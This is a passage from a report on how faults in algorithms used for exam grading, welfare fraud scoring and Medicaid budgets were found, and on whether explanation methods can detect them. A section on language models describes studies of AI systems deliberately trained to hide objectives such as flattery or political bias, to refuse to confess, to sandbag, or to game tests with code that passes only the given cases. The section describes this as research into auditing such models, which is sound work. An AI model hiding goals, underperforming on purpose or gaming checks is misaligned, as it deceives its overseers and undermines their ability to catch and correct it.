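| 11 July | House of Commons Education Committee | Disadvantaged pupils could lose out, and Ofqual should publish the model for scrutiny | Ofqual withheld the details until results day |
| 4 August | Scotland's results | A similar exercise lowered about 125,000 grades and hit pupils in poor areas hardest | Scotland restored the grades on 11 August; England offered extra grounds for appeal |
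| 7 August | Huy Duong, a parent | About 39% of A-level grades in England would fall | Ofqual did not change the method |

Coles was, if anything, too generous, since even in history the model had reached only 68% in Ofqual's tests.

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, gave the most detailed warnings. It wrote to Ofqual in April, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*, and repeated its concerns a week before the English results in its *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020). The society accepted that teachers' grades would be too high and that some adjustment was necessary. But it pointed out that rankings are least reliable in the middle of a class, and that a school's spread of grades can change from year to year even when its average is steady. It suggested collecting each pupil's coursework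 and mock exam results so that Ofqual could adjust grades individually.

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) also offered two of its fellows as advisers, but Ofqual required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. In a letter to the statistics regulator, the RSS (2020) said that the agreement would have stopped them from commenting on the chosen model for years, and that Ofqual never officially answered its objections. In its reply of 21 August, Ofqual (2020) said that it had answered on 3 July. According to Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*, it also said that the agreement protected only confidential information shared within the advisory group and left members free to comment on the model.

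Outsiders had little to examine before results day. In a letter to schools, Ofqual (2020) promised full transparency but said it would publish the model's precise details only on results days. The Royal Statistical Society saw no risk that earlier publication would let schools game the system, since they had already submitted their grades and rankings.

Even a general description was enough to predict some of what happened. Anyone who knew that a school's past results would largely determine its grades could foresee Maya's problem. Estimating how many pupils would lose a grade took one more piece of information, which was how far teachers' grades exceeded earlier results. Ofqual's final figures show how this works:

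| Cumulative share of grades | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' grades | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% | 87.0% | 96.4% | 99.7% |
| Final grades | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 78.0% | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gap (points) | 5.0 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

A gap of 5 points at A* means that five of every 100 grades had to drop below that boundary. The gaps add up to 40.8 points, so the model had to lower grades by a total of about 41 steps per 100 grades. Most of the lowered grades would drop by only one step, so roughly 40% of grades had to fall. Duong forecast 39%, and the actual figure was 39.1%.

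This kind of reasoning needs no outcome data, so people can use it to find faults before a system harms anyone, as they sometimes can by reading the system's code. It is less useful for measuring how serious a fault is. Duong's forecast, for instance, did not show that the model was wrong, because many grades should have fallen if teachers had been too generous. Outsiders also could not work out how often the model would give the wrong grade, because Ofqual had not published the tests needed to do so.

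### Results day and the reversal

Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model lowered 39.1%, left 58.7% as the teachers had set them and raised 2.2%. It lowered about 25,000 of them by two or more grades.

People usually cannot see that an algorithm has made a mistake about them. A patient whom Epic's sepsis model missed did not know what her score should have been, and a Robodebt claimant did not know how many others had received the same kind of bill. But A-level pupils could compare their result with the grade their teachers had chosen. They all got their results on the same morning, and many immediately lost a university place. Parents complained to their MPs, pupils protested outside the education ministry, and reporters easily found top pupils from weak schools whose grades had fallen. In the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, some owners abandoned an algorithm within hours after harm was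 discovered, while others took years.

The comparison with teachers' grades could mislead, however, as Ofqual argued in its defence. Had those grades stood, the share at A or above would have risen from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using teachers' grades would have penalised pupils whose teachers had been strict. These are good reasons for adjusting the grades somehow, but they don't justify capping Maya's grade because of how earlier pupils at her school had done.

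On 17 August the government gave pupils their teachers' grades, or the model's grade if that was higher. Top grades rose more than in any year for at least two decades. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* later acknowledged that the adjustment "did not command public confidence", which is not an admission that it was inaccurate. Nobody can check whether the model's grades or the teachers' were more accurate, because the pupils never sat the exams. The best evidence against the model is still its formula and the tests on 2019 data, both of which Ofqual had before it released any grades.

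## Faults found by reading code, rules and models

Critics of the 2020 exam grades had to work from a general description of Ofqual's model. In Rotterdam, Idaho and Arkansas, outsiders obtained the formulas or software behind decisions about welfare and home care, and found faults that a general description would not have revealed. In Idaho and Arkansas, they got access only by suing after the state cut people's care.

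### Rotterdam's model file

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. In 2017 the city began using a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. The model scored each recipient from 0 to 1, and the top 10% were at risk of an investigation. Some people under investigation only had to send in bank statements, while others had inspectors in their homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes one mother who complained about investigators who had searched her laundry and counted toothbrushes. An official review upheld her complaint, which did not concern the model.

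The model was the same type as Epic's second sepsis model. It used 315 inputs and combined 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person. The city had trained it on 12,707 people it had already investigated. Honest mistakes and deliberate cheating had the same label in the training data.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining Rotterdam's model. The newsroom's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. The reporters focused on Rotterdam because it was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code, not because its model was unusual. The city first sent its training code, a list of the inputs ranked by importance, its own performance tests and a handbook for its data scientists. It released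 the model file, which the reporters needed to calculate anyone's score, only when it faced possible court action.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of each input. The page's source code contained the training records, without names. The city said this was a mistake and asked the reporters to delete the data. The reporters took legal advice and decided to keep it until they had published. The records did not show which people had broken the rules, and the city would not provide that information.

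### Changing one characteristic at a time

Once the reporters had the model file, they could test a government system much as Buolamwini and Gebru had tested commercial products. To measure the effect of gender, they made two copies of the training records, changed everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference between a person's two scores was due to gender. They also compared the scores of the men and women in the original records, which combines the effect of gender with the effects of other traits that tend to go with it.

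They needed the code as well as the model file because the inputs depended on one another in more than 130 ways. If they had marked a childless man as a father without also changing his number of children, they would have been testing the model on someone who could not exist.

People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in the high-risk group as those who had. When the reporters changed only that input, the ratio was still above 1.5, and when they changed all the inputs about Dutch proficiency together, it was about 2.2. The model had no input for ethnicity, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

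Parents were about twice as likely as other people to be in the high-risk group. Most of that difference came from other characteristics that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. When the reporters gave everyone one child in the data and changed nothing else, the share of people above the high-risk threshold rose only from 10% to about 10.9%.

Comparing the average scores of real women and men understated the effect of gender. Women scored only 0.01 higher, but changing gender alone from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02 and made women 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Something else about the women in the data, perhaps better Dutch, partly offset the penalty for being a woman. An auditor with only the scores could easily have missed how much the model relied on gender.

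Small effects could together lead to an investigation. The reporters started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed him step by step into a single mother they called Sara. Anyone ranked above roughly 27,000 was at risk of investigation.

| Change | Rank out of 30,000 |
|---|---|
| Typical man | 16,815 |
| Now a woman | 21,357 |
| With two children | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 26,758 |
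| Struggling to pay bills | 28,717 |

The ranks are estimates, because the reporters had to simulate the other people's scores from an average and a spread that the city supplied.

Age mattered more than gender or parenthood. Changing age alone could raise the average risk score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Those higher scores were based on very few examples, because only 52 people in the training data were under 27. About 880 would have matched their share of the city's welfare recipients.

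The reporters found some faults without running any tests. Caseworkers could write comments about a person's attitude, and the software turned any comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0. A note that someone was keen to achieve results therefore affected her score in the same way as a note that she was not. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes. About half the people in the data had the language code 0, and the city could not say what that code meant.

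### Weak accuracy and the city's reply

According to the city's own documents, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks had found some violation in about 21% of cases. If the two figures are comparable, checks on the people the model flagged would have found violations in about 32% of cases, and roughly two thirds of those people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but a flag from a model this weak is a poor reason to search someone's home.

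The reporters showed that the model penalised people for characteristics such as gender, which is a fault under a standard of equal treatment even if the groups differ in how often they break the rules. They could not show that the model was wrong more often about women or about people with poor Dutch, because they did not know who had really broken the rules and so could not compare false positive rates, as ProPublica had done for COMPAS.

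Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times without removing the bias, and suspended the model in 2021 after a critical outside review. That year a city councillor, Richard Moti, had insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". The bias had been found and the model suspended before the reporters published in March 2023. The reporters told the public how large the effects were and gave details such as how comments were treated. The city now regards the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

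### Idaho's hidden spreadsheet

Idaho sets a yearly care budget for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. The money comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Around 2012, many of these budgets suddenly fell. One man's budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence if his services were reduced.

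Several people asked a legal aid lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, for help. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, Eppink (2023) told a US Senate committee that he had "naively" written to the state to ask how it calculated the budgets. The state replied that the method was a trade secret. He helped 13 people sue, and within a few weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the method.

The secret formulas were in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) shows that the spreadsheet started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer in an assessment. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other needs.

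Anyone can follow a sum like that, but it doesn't show whether the amounts are right. The lawyers had to find out where the amounts came from, so they obtained the state's records and questioned its officials under oath. The state had derived the formulas from past spending, using records that were in very poor condition:

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 3,512 |
| After discarding plainly wrong records | about 2,200 |
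| After discarding unrecognised Medicaid numbers | about 1,570 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

One of the discarded records gave a single person's budget as $24 million. The court put the share of unused records at 66%, but these counts imply 79%. The state argued that the remaining sample was big enough. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones, and the state's analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented.

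A programme manager estimated that about 15% of people might need more than the formula gave them, but the state had never checked how many budgets were too low. Staff raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, though the people who got a review were probably not typical. The state later abolished these reviews. The state pointed out that the average person did not spend their whole budget, but the judge answered that hundreds of people could still have too little.

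No official could explain the cuts. Eppink said that, under questioning, each official named a colleague who supposedly understood the formula, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle" (quoted in Stanley, 2017, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*). In 2016 the court ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and was unconstitutional, and ordered the state to overhaul the system and test it regularly.

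Eppink's side paid three experts over $40,000 and used more than 2,000 hours of lawyers' and paralegals' time to win the ruling and a settlement. The court awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in fees for the first four years. If the state had hired the same experts before using the formula, it would have paid about a tenth of those fees.

The state then chose a new assessment tool. Its publisher wanted to keep the assessors' manual from the people assessed, although it sold the manual on its website for $130. In 2023 a federal judge suggested that the state could instead find a tool whose publisher did not withhold such information, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). By then the lawyers had pre-launch test results for the new system. In one group, budgets would have met the needs of 23% of people "not at all" and of another 23%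 only "somewhat". In 2024 the court appointed a special master to help create a system that complies with the settlement, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

### Arkansas and one woman's answers

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person on Medicaid should get. In January 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm. Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but the software used the answers to put each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that a state review in May 2016 found cuts to the hours of 47% of the people in the programme, or about 4,000. The state had not projected the size of the cuts, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data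 it had based the hours on.

People who had lost hours complained to Legal Aid, and one of its lawyers, Kevin De Liban, sued in May 2016 on behalf of Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that the algorithm had cut Jacobs from 46 hours a week to 35 and Ledgerwood from 56 to 32.

The algorithm filled 16 pages. The head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. An error came to light at the trial in October 2016, when Brant Fries, who had designed the system, worked out Jacobs's group from her answers and got a different result from the state's software.

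The software company had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that these problems reduced hundreds of people's hours. Fries later denied that leaving out diabetes was an error, arguing that New York used the same version, but the company admitted the cerebral palsy mistake.

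Both courts ruled against the state for giving inadequate notice, not for these errors. The federal judge found only that the state had failed to explain the cut to Jacobs properly, and he rejected her claim that the state lacked clear standards, according to Justia's *Jacobs v. Gillespie*. In May 2018 a state court barred the algorithm for everyone because the state had not given the public adequate notice of the new rule, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' own account. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, written from De Liban's side, credits press coverage with making the state fix the errors. The state brought in another system in 2019, and De Liban told The Markup that the new algorithm removed about 30% of previously eligible people from the programme.

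### Testing and checking instead of explaining

In Idaho and Arkansas, lawyers read the formulas after people had noticed the harm. The reporters in the Rotterdam case needed records laws and the prospect of a court case, even though they did not start from complaints about the model. Classified by how the faults were discovered, the Idaho and Arkansas cases are lawsuits and the Rotterdam case is a records request.

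People can read a system's code, rules or model before it affects anyone. According to Upturn's *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub*, advocates and benefit recipients in Missouri helped stop a bad algorithm before it took effect. This is the advocates' own account, but it is consistent with what happened in Idaho. Lawyers there already had a court settlement when the state proposed its second system, and they could see test results before anyone lost care.

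None of these investigators needed an explanation method such as SHAP. Rotterdam's reporters ran the actual model to answer specific questions, such as whether being a woman raises the score. Fries compared the software's answer with the rule it was supposed to apply, and Idaho's experts examined the data behind the formulas. The nearest thing to an explanation was the importance ranking that Rotterdam released, which put age first, but such a ranking does not show whether being young raises or lowers a score. An official could have used SHAP to calculate how much a caseworker's comment had added to someone's score, but would still have had to read how the software coded comments to learn that praise and criticism counted the same.

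Idaho had in effect given people this kind of explanation by including a copy of each person's budget calculation with the disputed notices. The court rejected the notices because they did not explain why the budget had fallen. Nobody could have learned from the calculation that the state had discarded most of its data.

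## Whether explanation methods can detect such faults

Nobody appears to have discovered any of the faults described so far with SHAP, LIME or a saliency map. That is only weak evidence against these methods, because in most cases nobody seems to have tried them. A fairer test is to ask whether someone could have recognised the fault from the output of a perfect attribution method, one that gives the true contribution of every input to every score.

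| Fault | What a correct attribution would display | Could a reader recognise the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model flagged patients whom doctors already suspected | Antibiotic orders raise the score | Yes, a clinician could |
| Optum's algorithm predicted costs, not illness | Diagnoses and past costs raise the score | No |
| COMPAS had unequal false positive rates | Age and criminal history raise or lower the score | No |
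| COMPAS forms contained wrong answers | The wrong answer and its effect | Yes, the defendant could |
| Face software made more errors for some groups | Parts of the face | No |
| Robodebt averaged yearly pay | Pay is higher than reported earnings | Only if the label mentioned averaging |
| MiDAS treated silence as fraud | Mismatched records and no reply | Yes |
| The Dutch childcare model used citizenship | Not being a Dutch citizen raises the score | Yes |
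| DUO's profile selected students from migrant families | Youth, vocational education and a short distance to parents raise the score | Probably not |
| The exam model capped pupils at weak schools | The school's past results and the pupil's rank set the grade | Yes |
| Rotterdam's model penalised women and people with poor Dutch | Gender and language raise the score | Yes |
| Rotterdam's software treated praise and criticism alike | A caseworker's comment changes the score | No |
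| Idaho's formula rested on bad data | A dollar amount for each need | No |
| Arkansas's software left out diabetes | Diabetes contributes nothing | Only if the reader knew the intended rule |

The last column is a judgement, and it probably flatters the methods, since a fault is easier to recognise after reading about it.

### Sensible inputs and suspicious ones

Optum's algorithm is the clearest example of a fault that explanation methods would not have detected. The fault was in the choice of target, so a correct attribution would have looked reasonable to a doctor. Attributions also cannot reveal unequal error rates, because an attribution describes how a model arrived at one score, while a false positive rate depends on what later happened to many people.

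*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide for evaluating medical AI, suggests checking whether inputs such as age, race or gender have disproportionate importance. This check would have worked in Rotterdam, where gender was an input. But Optum's algorithm did not use race and DUO's profile did not use ethnicity, so both would have passed it. The checklist also recommends measuring how a model treats different groups, which could have exposed DUO's profile if the agency had known the students' backgrounds.

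An input that the model should not use is much easier to spot. In a logistic regression with independent inputs, the SHAP contribution of an input to the log-odds is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.1 in the sepsis model and that one patient in five has such an order. For a patient with an order, the contribution is 1.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.88, which multiplies her predicted odds of sepsis by e^0.88, or about 2.4. A doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" at the top of the reasons for an alert could spot the problem, though the inputs that Epic's software already displayed do not seem to have led to any public discovery.

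*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives a similar example from intensive care, where visits by a priest strongly predicted imminent death in one model. Staff or relatives presumably call a priest when they already think the patient is dying.

Occasionally an attribution can also expose a bad target. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the training records, because doctors had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. More records of the same kind would have confirmed the model's predictions, but a doctor who saw asthma lowering the risk would have objected at once. Past spending moved Optum's scores in the direction doctors would expect, so it would not have prompted the same objection.

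### Planted faults

Famous cases are a poor sample for judging a method because they include only faults that somebody found. Experimenters can avoid this by building a fault into a model and checking whether an explanation reveals it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. The researchers made heat maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with an ideal map that attributed the network's decisions entirely to the background. On their similarity scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.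 With a more lenient ideal map, all 15 scored at least 0.78. Most of the heat maps therefore revealed the fault, at least to someone who knew that the background was the problem.

The heat maps were little use for finding wrong labels. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures, the maps for those pictures looked much like the maps from a model trained on the correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Some methods also gave nearly the same map after the researchers reset the weights in the network's upper layers, so their maps must have depended little on what those layers had learned.

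In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. They looked at a model's predictions and heat maps and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it for sale. The median ratings for three kinds of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the maps for the latter model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on mislabelled data, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

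An auditor usually does not know what to look for. In a second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much that matters, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. They planted a false cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class.

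On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's heat maps resembled an ideal map of the tag fairly well (similarity of 0.65 to 0.81). But the heat maps of a clean model, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it (0.46 to 0.61). On the dog photos, the simplest method scored higher for the clean model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71), so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model was faulty. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

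The researchers also compared the two models' heat maps on images without the tag, which an engineer unaware of the cue would probably look at. They concluded that the maps gave no sign of the fault. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four methods the maps of the faulty and clean models were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays). In practice, though, an engineer has no clean model to compare with the faulty one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues.

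Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. They warned some participants about possible false cues and gave the others no warning. One group saw heat maps. Another saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has named, such as stripes. A third saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

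| | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which indicates some doubt but not rejection. The training images lowered the clean model's rating just as much. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV can only test for a cue that somebody has already thought of.

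### Clinicians with a biased model

Regulators have suggested that explanations could help doctors notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised survey of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

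Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The AI changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
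|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When clinicians used the biased model, heat maps seemed to raise their accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left them about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

The researchers had made the bias easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over and whose heat map highlighted low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice such maps and stop relying on the model.

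The clinicians took an online survey, and each saw only three biased predictions. A technician who went through hundreds of heat maps might well notice that the model kept highlighting bones. The study is therefore good evidence that heat maps don't protect users of a faulty model, but weaker evidence about whether auditors could use them to find the fault.

Heat maps may not add much to a sound model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% with heat maps as well, but the further gain was not significant.

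### Shortcuts that heat maps did reveal

The best evidence that explanation methods can detect such faults comes from image models that had learned a false cue nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photos, and found that for the label "horse" it focused on a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photos. When the researchers removed the tag from a photo, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this if the test photos carried the same tags.

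Inspecting thousands of heat maps one at a time is impractical, so the researchers also developed SpRAy, which groups similar ones. It makes a heat map for every image in a class and shrinks the maps to a common size. To decide how many groups there are, it computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where the matrix W contains the similarity of each pair of maps and the diagonal matrix D contains each map's total similarity. Each well-separated group produces one eigenvalue near zero, so the number of eigenvalues before a clear jump indicates how many groups a person should inspect. A group of maps that all highlight the same corner would stand out even if nobody had suspected a tag, but a person would still have to recognise that the tag is not part of the horse.

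DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined heat maps with external data. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays in the same way as several published models. The X-rays of infected people came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and those of other people came from a single US hospital, so the networks could use any difference between the two sources as a sign of the disease. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

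The researchers then used heat maps to find out why. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, added arrows, and the edges of the image. To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between X-rays of infected and uninfected people. This changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. They eventually audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

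In this study, external validation provided the first measured sign of the fault, and heat maps helped to diagnose it. The networks also relied partly on how patients were positioned, which the heat maps highlighted but the external data could have missed. Position differed between infected and uninfected people in the Spanish X-rays as well, so this shortcut would have kept working on the external data and made the networks look better than they were. DeGrave and colleagues therefore consider external validation insufficient on its own.

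Heat maps are less suited to cues that are spread over a whole image, such as the blur in the planted-fault experiments. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the training data instead, which does not require explaining any diagnostic model. Its "detectives" are classifiers that respond to only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective separates infected from uninfected images in a dataset with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, a model trained on that dataset could use the property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

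### Hidden objectives in language models

Language models take in text, so they have no named inputs such as "antibiotics ordered". Auditors with inside access instead use tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into something readable. Researchers test these tools by training a model to have a secret habit or aim, then asking investigators who haven't been told the secret to find it. In an exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective.

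In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the model under test, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

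With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without any inside access. A helper model wrote many varied beginnings of texts, the model under test continued them, and the agent read the results. The tools that used inside access did worse:

- On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.
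- On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference.
- On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points.

An internal tool sometimes helped in individual cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts on one such model. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that often have a recognisable meaning. With each of two tools that had no access to the model's internals, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

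The agent also had the same difficulty as the readers in the table at the start of this section. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found relevant features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never worked out what the model was doing.

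*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a much better result. The researchers planted aims such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse, and the internal feature that named the aim ranked first in all six runs. But they ranked the features by comparing prompts that brought out the aim with prompts that didn't. Investigators who don't know the aim can't choose such prompts, so the result is better evidence for diagnosis than for detection.

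Access to a model's internals can also help auditors find faults without explaining how the model works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples, which brings out hidden behaviours even if the auditor does not know what triggers them. Nobody has yet compared this method thoroughly with the others.

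Inside access does not guarantee success. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a team with such access misjudged four of five models when asked which were hiding their abilities.

Findings from planted behaviours may also not apply to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, which would make their models easier to audit than models whose problems arose by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also states that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

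### Detection and diagnosis

Attributions can reveal a suspicious input, but they rarely reveal a bad target and cannot measure unequal error rates. In most cases where a suspicious input was the problem, it already appeared in a scorecard, formula or list of inputs, so nobody needed an attribution method to see it. An attribution would also have shown how much the input affected each person's score.

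The methods are more useful for images and text, where no such list exists. The horse tag shows that they can detect a fault before anyone suspects it, but the researchers who found it also knew what a horse looks like and tested their suspicion by moving the tag. When people in the experiments had only an explanation and no idea what to look for, they mostly failed to reject the faulty model. The methods have been more reliable after a drop in accuracy or a complaint has shown that something is wrong.

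Explanations could also help people contest decisions about themselves. An accurate attribution would have shown Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner whose COMPAS form contained a wrong answer, whether the mistake had raised his score.

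## Tallies of discovery routes and the cases nobody hears about

Outsiders discovered most of the faults in the famous cases. In the larger collections of cases that researchers have compiled, outsiders also usually discovered more faults than insiders did. But nearly all of these collections consist of cases that became public, so they mostly leave out faults that organisations found and fixed quietly.

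### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled automated systems. The researchers found them by asking experts in each country for examples and searching news reports and official documents. In only 31 cases was the system already in use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that seem to have come before any use. The remaining systems were ended during development or after a pilot.

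Of the 31 systems in use, 17 attracted critical media coverage before they were cancelled, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. These add up to 35, so at least four systems were in both groups.

Across all 61 systems, the researchers recorded every factor that had influenced the decision. The most common were:

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
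| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

With three smaller factors that the table leaves out, the total is 147, or about 2.4 per system. (The 31 systems in the first row are not the same group as the 31 in use.)

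The first row suggests that agencies notice more problems themselves than the famous cases imply. However, an agency's reason for cancelling a system may not show how the fault was discovered. The agency might doubt a system only after reading about it in a newspaper, or might cite poor results because that is less embarrassing than admitting discrimination. The Dutch tax office dropped citizenship from its childcare model because citizenship no longer improved the predictions. In a tally like this one, that would count as a decision about effectiveness, although the fault was discrimination.

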